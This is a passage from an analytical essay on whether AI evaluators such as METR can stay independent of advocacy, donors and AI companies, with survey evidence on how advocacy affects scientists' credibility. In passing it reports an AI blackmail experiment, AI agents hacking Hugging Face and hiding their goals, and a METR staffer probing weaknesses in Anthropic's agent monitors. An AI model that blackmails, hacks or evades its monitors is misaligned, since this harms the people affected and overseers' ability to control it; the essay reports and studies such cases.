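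Bills of this type very rarely become law, and MPs often introduce them to draw attention to a subject. The government declined to support this one but left open narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). On 19 November the Commons chamber held its first debate on regulating advanced AI (previewed in Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). In under two years, politicians had gone from rarely mentioning superintelligence to debating a ban, but Parliament had not passed any of ControlAI's proposals.

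ControlAI mostly reaches backbenchers rather than ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Advocates can fairly say that if experts keep quiet about policy, ministers will hear mainly from companies.

Politicians did listen to talk of extinction, at least in Britain, so on that narrower question Alfour was right and the experts who warned him were wrong. It is much less clear how much of the later support came from ControlAI's briefings. Ben Lake, the Welsh MP who led the November debate, pointed to AI systems that had hacked companies and breached government systems, which would have worried MPs even without the briefings.

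Researchers and companies supplied many of the facts that the campaign's supporters used. In the January debate, for example, Lord Goldsmith cited Anthropic's blackmail experiment. ControlAI is an advocacy group and doesn't claim to be a neutral tester. Its success is good evidence that advocacy groups should speak plainly, but is at least as consistent with Leicht's proposal for separate organisations as with the idea that evaluators should campaign.

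### Can any expert be free of values?

Some philosophers object to neutral expertise on deeper grounds, arguing that scientists can't keep values out of their work even if they never mention policy. Richard Rudner made this argument in 1953. Heather Douglas revived it in a 2000 paper and developed it in her book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009).

Anyone who accepts or rejects a scientific claim might be wrong, and philosophers call this inductive risk. How much evidence a sensible person demands depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than we do that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Deciding when to stop testing and accept a claim therefore requires both evidence and a value judgement about how much the possible mistakes matter.

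Suppose an AI company has promised extra safeguards for any model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. An evaluator has to say whether a new model has reached that threshold, and the test results are suggestive but not conclusive. If the evaluator wrongly says no, the company releases a dangerous model without the safeguards. If it wrongly says yes, the company spends money and time on safeguards it didn't need, and people wait longer for a useful product.

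Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *M* the cost of missing a real danger and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Saying yes has the lower expected cost when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad, the evaluator should say yes once the probability of danger passes 50%. If a missed danger is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. Two evaluators who agree that the probability is 5% can therefore give opposite answers. Further testing might change their estimate, but they would still have to judge how bad a delayed product is compared with a possible epidemic.

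Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report the probability and let someone else decide. An evaluator could say "about 5%" and leave the threshold to the government. This would remove the largest value judgement from its report, but smaller ones would remain. Douglas discussed studies of the chemical dioxin in which pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed cancer. AI evaluators make similar judgements that affect their estimates, such as whether a run that crashed counts as a failure, or how long to keep trying before they conclude that a model can't do something.

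Douglas is right that an evaluator can't be entirely free of values, but that doesn't mean it should campaign. She argues that values may affect how much evidence a scientist requires but must not take the place of evidence. Under her rule, an evaluator that fears catastrophe may demand strong proof before it calls a model safe, but it may not inflate its count of rogue agents to help a bill pass.

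Institutions also routinely make value judgements without campaigning. A weather service that issues flood warnings at a 20% chance has decided that missing a flood is worse than raising a false alarm. That judgement does not require its forecasters to lobby for higher sea walls.

An evaluator can be open about these judgements in much the same way. Before testing, it can state which mistake it more wants to avoid and what result would count as crossing the threshold. Preferably, a government or another outside body will have set that threshold. After testing, the evaluator can show whether a stricter or looser threshold would have changed the answer. METR found that some of Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. That would be enough for a reader who thinks reasonable suspicion justifies action, but not for one who wants proof.

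## The case that separation is only apparent while money and staff are shared

An evaluator that states its threshold in advance still has to convince readers that it applied the threshold fairly. Some critics doubt that today's evaluators can do this, however carefully they avoid campaigning. They point out that evaluators, advocacy groups and AI companies share investors and donors, hire from the same small pool and often work in the same buildings. These critics think a separate name and board change very little. METR's opponents have used these facts against it, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives.

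### What the critics object to

Bak-Coleman sees a simple pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities create evaluators, and staff move between all of them. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, was its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Guidelight's Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics before working for a funder of AI safety.

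This overlap is a problem even if everyone involved is honest. Readers normally trust a finding more when two evaluators agree on it. If the two share advisers and donors, they probably share some blind spots too, and their agreement is weaker evidence.

Bak-Coleman swaps AI for oil to show how the arrangement looks from outside. The companies become BP and Shell, the charity "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluator "Cleaner Futures". He also links to a Cochrane review of medical research, which found that manufacturers' studies of their own drugs and devices were about 27% more likely to report favourable results than other studies. That is good evidence that money can bias research, but it concerns companies paying for studies of their own products, which METR doesn't let them do. The oil comparison is also loose, because AI donors have spent heavily on warnings that the technology they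 invested in could kill everyone, and oil investors have rarely done anything similar. We therefore can't infer from a donor's AI shares which findings the donor would prefer.

Bak-Coleman would probably answer that he is writing about structure and public trust, not donors' intentions. He applies METR's own test, which is whether an outsider who knew every tie would have "materially less trust in the assessment", and many outsiders clearly would.

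Gyges is more concerned with power. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so he doubts that METR could even record what Anthropic does. Bass thinks the shared money makes AI sound too dangerous, but Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies to stand up to them.

### Following the money from Anthropic's shares

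The chain that critics cite most often starts with Anthropic's shares and ends at METR. It has four links:

1. An investor gives shares to a foundation. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. According to Bass, the stock now belongs to Good Ventures, the foundation Moskovitz set up with Cari Tuna, and rose in value from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Moskovitz can't spend the foundation's money on himself, but the foundation can give away more if Anthropic does well.
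2. The foundation follows a grantmaker's advice. Good Ventures is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, whose staff recommend where the money should go. They have real power over the groups they support, because they can decline to renew a grant.
3. The grantmaker pays RAND. A grant record reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* shows a gift of $10 million over three years, dated September 2025. It was for RAND's work on Canary, a project to develop better tests for dangerous AI capabilities.
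4. RAND pays METR. Gyges writes that METR's latest funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. He suspects an unspoken understanding that the money would end up at METR, and admits that he can't prove it.

The third link is well documented, but most of the evidence for the fourth comes from Gyges. The grant record lists only RAND as the recipient. Almost a year earlier, METR had announced separate support for Canary from the Audacious Project, a funding scheme housed at TED. Even if every link is correct, two organisations with their own staff and aims handled the money before METR did. Nobody has produced evidence that Moskovitz or Coefficient Giving tried to change a METR finding.

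Critics could have cited more direct funding links. METR thanks Schmidt Sciences on its website, along with donors who gave on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, co-founded Schmidt Sciences, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has supplied most of the money that the Fund directs. Both men invested in Anthropic in the same round as Moskovitz. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists more than $34 million in direct funding from Coefficient Giving since March 2025, including $22.7 million for general support in October 2026.

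An evaluator whose funder holds Anthropic shares has a real but modest financial incentive not to damage the company. Suppose that half of a foundation's assets are Anthropic shares, and that a damning report lowers the share price by 10%. The foundation would lose 5% of its assets. If it then cut every grant in proportion, an evaluator that receives $10 million a year would lose $500,000. The evaluator has more to fear from the grantmaker's staff, who could end the whole grant, and from Anthropic, which could end its access.

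Most large endowments own shares in a wide range of companies, including Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind and part of Anthropic. A ban on money from anyone with AI shares would rule out nearly every foundation, so it makes more sense to worry about donors with a large part of their wealth in one company.

### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

The dispute over independence became more urgent in autumn 2026, when evaluators moved into the companies' offices. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

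METR's right to publish had improved quickly. For its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), published on 1 September, METR wrote a draft that Anthropic could edit, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic could still have vetoed METR's October review. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company has no veto under the new arrangement. It can still require redactions.

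A company without a veto can't block a report, but it can still make the report hard to check by removing evidence. Anthropic removed evidence from the assessment of how far AI was speeding up its research, and METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Shared money and friendships do the most harm to a report's credibility when it depends on the evaluator's judgement in this way.

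OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo's terms are the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training data, records and staff, as the assessment requires |
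| Publication | METR publishes its results, with no company veto | Apollo publishes two reports, including the questions it couldn't assess |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What readers learn about redactions | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions |

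Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. So if an employee describes a serious problem, the only trace in the report may be a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Some such rule is reasonable because employees can be wrong about their own company, but this version gives OpenAI a good deal of control over what its staff can reveal.

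METR's work at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results, and METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's arrangement looks more like consulting, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

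Mowshowitz welcomes all four choices but thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He adds that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

Both companies can also end these arrangements. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges finds this comparison outrageous because a bank can't remove its supervisor. He is right about the difference in power, which would remain even if METR replaced all its donors.

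METR's Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, also doubts the comparison between evaluators and auditors. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. AI evaluators have no equivalent of the accepted rules that accountants use to check a company's books. She wants companies to make more of the evidence public, which would also let readers rely less on the evaluator being independent.

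### The UN panel's donors

Critics have made the same complaint about the UN's scientific panel on AI. On 21 September 2026 the panel released its first thematic brief, on the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel thought the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had failed, but was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do.

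Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. His headline, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, describes the UN's response. Many institutions would not have acknowledged as much in the same week. To use the admission, readers need to know which members have which ties and whether those members worked on the brief.

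The brief is poor evidence of bias in OpenAI's favour, since it was unflattering to the company. But a donor with Anthropic shares might not mind criticism of a rival, and one who fears AI might welcome an alarming brief. If the panel has enough donors, a determined critic can find a motive for any conclusion. The panel would do better to have rules that it follows whatever it concludes.

The UN's AI panel started without those rules. The governments that created it couldn't agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. At the IPCC, by contrast, an assembly of all member states decides the procedures, including those on conflicts of interest. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* notes that the panel named its funders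 (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but didn't disclose how much each gave. It's hard to judge a donor's influence without knowing what share of the work it paid for.

### The evaluators' replies

METR's main reply is that it has never accepted money from AI companies. Barnes had said that METR would consider donations from these companies' employees within limits, but its website now says that it can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. Its other donors are fairly varied and include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. With that much money from many sources, METR can afford to lose one donor.

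Free use of the companies' models is harder to defend. Gyges points out that METR refuses cash but accepts something worth millions of dollars. Free access seems reasonable when METR is testing a company's model, since a food inspector shouldn't have to buy the sample. But Barnes says in *Quick takes* that several companies also give METR free access for research outside any particular evaluation. That is closer to a subsidy, and METR would have to replace it if a company took offence and withdrew it. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. METR could meet those criteria more fully by paying for the models it uses in general research, which its recent fundraising might allow.

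Evaluators such as Barnes also reply that they have to recruit from the same small pool of people as the companies. This is true and explains how the ties arose, but a shortage of candidates doesn't make former colleagues any more impartial.

Some evidence supports the reply that a shared donor doesn't direct findings. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In November it found it plausible that some of Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator trying to protect its donors' shares would be unlikely to publish either finding.

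Donors can influence which questions people study more easily than what they find. A funder who worries about losing control of AI will support organisations that study loss of control. Those organisations can report all their findings honestly, and outsiders will still see much more about rogue agents than about, say, lost jobs in the field's output as a whole. A wider range of funders would change that, but a recusal policy wouldn't.

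### Changing who pays

One proposal is for AI companies to pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on a single customer. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of what it invests in developing general-purpose AI. A company that invests $20 billion a year would pay $10 million, and one that invests $100 billion would pay $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would both select and pay the assessors.

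This would stop a company from punishing a critical assessor by withholding its fee. It wouldn't remove the companies' shared interests, such as avoiding strict laws, and they could all threaten to leave a fund that became too demanding. The proposal's authors also have ties of their own. Koivula was a fellow at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which works on assessing AI risks.

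Governments could pay instead. METR already earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. But governments want their own AI industries to succeed, and they sometimes nominate experts with obvious ties. When the UN General Assembly appointed its AI panel, Ukraine objected that Russia's nominee helped manage a leading state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. A new government can also stop funding an evaluator it dislikes.

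The best precedent is the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the makers of cars and engines created in 1980 to study how vehicle emissions affect health. Neither side trusted the other's science. Each paid about half of the institute's core budget, but neither ran it. The first chairman was Archibald Cox, well known for standing up to President Nixon as the Watergate special prosecutor. One committee of scientists chose the studies, and another, which had no part in choosing them, reviewed the results. The institute published its findings whichever side they favored, and it didn't recommend policies.

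The institute's hardest test came in the 1990s. Two large studies, one of them from Harvard, had linked fine airborne particles to earlier deaths, and the EPA relied on them when it set strict new limits in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data, which included private medical information. The institute arranged for an outside team to reanalyse the data in confidence, and in 2000 that team largely confirmed the original findings. Some opponents never accepted this. In 2018 the EPA, under new leadership, proposed a rule that could have excluded studies with confidential data from its decisions. Joint funding had helped settle the scientific question for people willing to be persuaded, which is probably the most any arrangement can do.

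AI evaluators could copy much of this, including the separate review committee and the confidential reanalysis. If METR can't publish its evidence, a second team could examine that evidence under the same secrecy rules and report whether it agrees with METR. But evaluators can't study an unreleased model unless its developer agrees, whereas air pollution researchers can measure the air without a carmaker's permission. A joint fund for AI would therefore need guaranteed access to models as well as money.

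### Changing who chooses the evaluator

Anthropic chose METR, and OpenAI chose its four assessors. Under Leicht's plan, outsiders would choose instead.

Good experimental evidence supports this. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied pollution audits of 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown. The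 rechecks may have mattered as much, and they are harder to arrange for a judgement about an AI model than for a reading from a chimney.

Randomly assigning auditors would be difficult in AI while only a handful of organisations can do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit with government-approved standards that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Transluce, Apollo Research or Epoch AI, so evaluators have again helped to design their own oversight, this time including a body that could put them out of business.

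Companies can also look outside the field for evaluators. Anthropic picked Accenture, a giant consulting firm that few people would associate with effective altruism. But Accenture has much larger commercial ties to Anthropic than METR does. It is the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Stanciuc. Universities might be a better source of outsiders, though their researchers would need time to learn how the companies train their models.

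Gyges suggests that METR could take a cheaper step immediately by hiring an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publishing the result. The firm couldn't judge METR's science, but it could trace the grants and job histories that outsiders now argue about with incomplete information.

### Selling the shares

Donors could remove part of the problem by selling their AI shares. Giving the shares to a foundation, as Moskovitz reportedly did, prevents private profit but leaves the foundation's future grants dependent on one company's success. Selling them and buying a broad mix of investments would largely end that dependence.

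A foundation might reasonably hesitate to sell its AI shares. If Bass's figures are right, Good Ventures would have given up more than $7 billion by selling in early 2025, and that money could pay for a great deal of malaria prevention and AI research. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell quickly, though a stock market listing would help. As a partial remedy, the foundation could put enough money for several years of evaluators' grants into a separate fund with no AI shares, and let outside trustees decide who receives it. METR and Epoch AI would then have no reason to watch Anthropic's share price, and the foundation could keep the rest of its stock.

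## Does advocacy cost experts their credibility?

Separate boards, donors and spokespeople require money or staff from an evaluator, and they are worth having only if people trust experts less for advocating. Leicht thinks people do, while Alfour thinks safety groups worry too much about looking respectable. Scientists disagree about this too. Messling, Lu and van Eck interviewed 47 climate scientists for *Advocacy defending science or destroying it*. Some feared that advocacy would invite accusations of bias, and some saw warning the public as their duty.

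Most studies of whether advocacy makes experts less credible have looked at climate scientists. The effect differs considerably depending on whether the expert urges people to act on a problem, backs a specific policy or backs a party. It may also depend on whether the speaker is one scientist or a whole institution.

### What people say they want

Most people don't object to scientists who advocate, at least in principle. For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), Cologna, Mede and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies. About a quarter chose the middle of the scale on questions like this, so roughly half agreed. More people, 83%, wanted scientists to explain science to the public.

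Conservatives and people on the right were less keen on scientists getting involved in policy. The United States has the same divide. A 2024 Pew Research Center survey found Democrats far more likely than Republicans to want scientists to take an active part in policy, according to Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024).

These surveys measure opinions about scientists in general. Someone who approves of advocacy in the abstract may be picturing a scientist who agrees with them. To find out how advocacy affects credibility, researchers have to show people a particular scientist arguing for a specific action.

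### Urging action and backing a policy

John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2014 and published the results in 2017. They showed each participant a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. The sample was 1,235 Americans, nationally representative and recruited online, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. The post came in six versions. In the mildest, Wilson reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had recently passed 400 parts per million. In others, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for unspecified action, argued for limiting emissions from coal-fired power plants, or argued for building more nuclear plants.

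In the study covered by Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*, a scientist's credibility fell only when he backed nuclear power, and only slightly. He lost none for backing limits on coal plant emissions, which is also a specific policy, so specificity alone can't explain the drop. The researchers suspected that people were reacting to nuclear power itself.

The study could easily have missed small losses of credibility, though. Six equal groups would have had about 206 people each. Groups of that size give a study an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level (a standard deviation measures how much ratings vary from person to person). If a third of the participants were conservatives, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect among them was nearly half a standard deviation. The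 result is good evidence that ordinary advocacy doesn't ruin a scientist's public credibility, but it doesn't rule out a smaller loss.

The conditions were also favorable to Wilson. Participants never saw the interview, nobody attacked him, and people rated all his posts as more scientific than political, as one of the researchers explained in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. He was an older white man, which fits the stereotype of a scientist and may have given him more freedom to advocate.

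Several of the same researchers then tested other topics. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) had 2,453 American adults rate the credibility of a scientist who discussed flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. The scientist either gave only information or also backed a controversial or uncontroversial solution. In the corrected figures (Beall and colleagues, *Correction*, 2019), backing the controversial solution for flu lowered the scientist's credibility score by 0.38, but backing the one for severe weather raised it by 0.26. For climate change, the difference was almost exactly zero. Part of the effect depended on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

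A more recent Dutch experiment found that advocacy helped a little. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) compared two of Pielke's roles, the science arbiter and the issue advocate. They gave 996 people an article by a fictional professor on replacing garden tiles with plants. He gave only the facts in one version, while in the other he told readers to get rid of their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Average credibility was between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7 for both versions, and slightly higher for the advocate.

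Readers mainly found the advocate more caring, and the anecdote about his garden may explain some of that. Garden tiles are also a very different policy question from AI regulation. Even so, the researchers found a small polarising effect. Readers worried about climate change thought better of the professor when he advocated, and those who weren't worried thought worse of him.

An older study that van Sebille and colleagues summarise matters more for evaluators. In that 2021 study of Americans and Germans, advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy, and more likely to be acting in society's interest. A professor might accept that trade, but an evaluator can't, because it asks people to believe measurements they can't check, and its objectivity is most of what it has to offer. A study that averages objectivity with warmth and honesty could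 show no loss of credibility even if people saw the evaluator as less objective.

The other result, from 2012, is that listeners trusted scientists less when the scientists used a persuasive tone instead of an informative one, but only because listeners had expected information. When the scientist was open about wanting to persuade, trust didn't fall. This supports Pielke's objection to stealth advocacy. It also suggests that PauseAI would lose little trust by campaigning, since everyone expects it to, while a body that calls itself neutral would lose more by saying the same things.

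### Backing a party

Appearing partisan damages a scientist's credibility much more. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) showed 1,704 Americans profiles of five fictional scientists. Each profile combined a Twitter biography and a real post to make the scientist look strongly or moderately Democratic, strongly or moderately Republican, or neutral. Participants rated each scientist's credibility from 0 to 10. The table gives the change compared with the neutral scientist.

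| Scientist's apparent politics | All participants | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | About the same | −26% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | About the same | −16% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

The researchers got nearly the same results from a second sample of 2,000. They also asked 135 journalists, who rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones. For Democratic scientists, the difference was 5%, too small to distinguish from zero, probably because many of the journalists were liberal.

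The size of the penalty for the strongly Republican scientist is uncertain. The post in that profile seems to have been about medicine, so some participants may have been judging the medical claim as well as the party. Participants were also somewhat younger and better educated than the average American.

Some campaigners advise AI experts to keep quiet about other political arguments, and these results support that advice. But keeping to their own subject doesn't protect experts much if that subject already divides the parties. Scientists who posted about their own discipline did no better than those who posted about something else.

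The same researchers also varied whether an economist shared research on a politically charged subject, with or without signs of party loyalty. Republicans found the economist less credible for sharing research that went against their views, even when the economist gave no sign of supporting a party. An evaluator that never recommends anything can therefore lose trust just by reporting a result that some readers dislike. Experiments on scientists who disclose their values have also found that the audience's views matter.

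Scientists tend to overestimate how much credibility they would lose through advocacy. When Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 scientists to predict the loss, the scientists expected a larger one than the experiment found. Many also said they hesitated to share political views online.

### When an institution takes a side

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang later ran an experiment, published in 2023, in which he told a random selection of participants about the endorsement. He received 4,260 responses. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement thought *Nature* was less well informed and more biased, and they asked for substantially fewer of its articles on covid vaccines and variants. The endorsement did little to change support for either candidate.

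The endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists who had nothing to do with it, but considerably less than it lowered their trust in *Nature*. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature"*, by Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, reports this result and larger effects among people who had thought *Nature* unlikely to endorse a candidate. This fits the finding about persuasive scientists, since in both cases people reacted most strongly when an expert did something unexpected.

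In *Science Shouldn't Be Political*, Hyde draws on *Nature*'s endorsements and on experiments to argue that scientists should generally stay out of politics, except in rare cases where the benefit to science outweighs the loss of trust. That is good advice about elections, but it is harder to justify for advocacy that isn't tied to a party. Dr Wilson, the scientist in Kotcher's study, called for limits on coal plants with no detectable loss of credibility.

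Evaluators fall into a gap between these experiments:

| | One scientist speaks | An institution speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Backs a policy | Little or no loss, except on some contested policies (Kotcher, Beall, van Sebille) | Not tested in these experiments |
| Backs a party | Loss that grows with the strength of the signal (Alabrese) | Large loss among the other party's supporters (Zhang) |

If METR endorsed a licensing law, it would be an institution backing a policy, a combination these studies didn't test. *Nature* differed from Dr Wilson both in being an institution and in backing a candidate, so nobody can tell from the studies how much of its loss of credibility came from each difference.

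People can distinguish between an institution's leaders and its scientists when asked to. In February 2026 the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,650 American adults about federal health agencies. Respondents had significantly more confidence in the agencies' career scientists than in their leaders, according to SSRS's *Americans More Confident in Career Scientists at U.S. Health Agencies Than Leaders* (2026). An evaluator's researchers might likewise keep some trust if their chief executive campaigned. But the survey named the two groups separately, and readers may not make that distinction when a headline gives only an evaluator's name, such as "METR".

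### How AI differs from climate change

Americans trust AI scientists less than climate scientists, but they disagree about them much less along political lines. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used Annenberg surveys that asked people to rate scientists from 1 to 5 on 13 qualities. These are some of the results:

| | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
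|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all qualities | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

AI scientists score 0.26 points lower than scientists in general on competence and 0.59 points lower on trustworthiness, so people doubt their motives more than their ability. Advocacy could increase that doubt if it looks self-interested, or reduce it if it looks like concern for the public. AI scientists' lowest score was on unintended consequences, which suggests that many people would welcome a warning from someone in the field.

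It isn't clear that METR would get the same ratings. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024) used the phrase "scientists working on artificial intelligence", which covers both the engineers who build the models and the people who test them for danger. Someone who distrusts OpenAI might give the whole group a low score and still be glad that an outsider was checking OpenAI's work.

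The small political gap helps anyone who wants to speak about AI policy. Disliking climate scientists is part of many conservatives' politics, and AI scientists don't yet have that problem. A survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 also found that AI was not a polarised issue, although the parties differed on whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026).

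Regulation of AI is popular with both parties' voters too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, found that 68%, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Fewer than one in ten in either party said it had done too much. If AI is like the subjects that Kotcher and Beall tested, an expert who calls for more regulation in general would lose little credibility with the public. Supporting a ban on superintelligence, or a particular bill, is riskier, because people who want more regulation may disagree about what it should be.

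These advantages may not last. The ratings of AI scientists date from February 2025, and the survey on regulation ended in July 2026. Both came before the September campaign against METR and the midterm elections, in which groups on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily. The parties were already 22 points apart on regulation. If the issue becomes associated with one party, an AI expert who backs a law will start to look like the partisan scientists in Alabrese's experiment.

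### Why the public's average reaction can mislead

Suppose an evaluator endorses a bill that Democrats already support, and the evaluator's credibility rises by 0.2 points among Democrats and falls by 0.2 among Republicans. If there are equal numbers of each, a survey would show no effect on average. But most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate to get past a filibuster, which usually means winning over some of the other party. The evaluator would have lost credibility among Republicans, whose votes the bill still needed.

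Cologna and colleagues found no country with low average trust in scientists, but warned that a distrustful minority could affect policy, especially if it included people in office. For example, one hostile committee chair can block a bill that most of the public wants.

Legislators also get their information differently from people in experiments. A participant reads one post and gives a score, while a legislator's staff will probably also hear from opposing lobbyists, who have an incentive to mention that the evaluator campaigns. A legislator may also use that fact against an evaluator whose findings they believe. A senator who thinks METR's figures are correct can still find it convenient to call METR biased, and no measure of credibility will detect that.

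Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* describes a 1980s petition that scientists signed about the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. A scientific institution might have assessed the plan independently, but it never did. It already seemed to have taken a side, and politicians could have dismissed whatever it said. This is a single case, told by someone with a strong view on the question, but it shows a harm that a public survey would miss. The government lost a source of advice, even though the petition may not have changed what anyone thought of the scientists.

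Legislators could also be more tolerant of advocacy than the public is, because they deal with advocates every day and know that most advocates want something. More than 125 British lawmakers have backed ControlAI's campaign, so open advocacy doesn't put off every legislator. But their support for a group's campaign doesn't show whether they would trust test results from a campaign group.

Neutrality may make little difference to committed opponents. Conservatives in Kotcher's study found Dr Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated. An evaluator that stays silent on policy to win over such opponents could give up its influence for nothing. It has more to gain from undecided people, and many in both parties are still undecided about AI.

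### What the evidence favours, and what nobody has tested

Alfour and Elmore are right that experts can warn the public plainly, and even call for action, without losing much credibility. An evaluator that softens an alarming finding because it fears looking like a campaigner is probably being too cautious. The evidence also favours admitting to advocacy over disguising it.

Leicht's case for separation is strongest on party politics. An evaluator should stay well away from candidates and from political committees like those tied to Public First Action, even committees that support both parties. It also has good reason to avoid endorsing contested bills, but the evidence for this is indirect. That evidence comes from the loss of perceived objectivity and from how people react to experts who surprise them, not from tests of an institution like METR.

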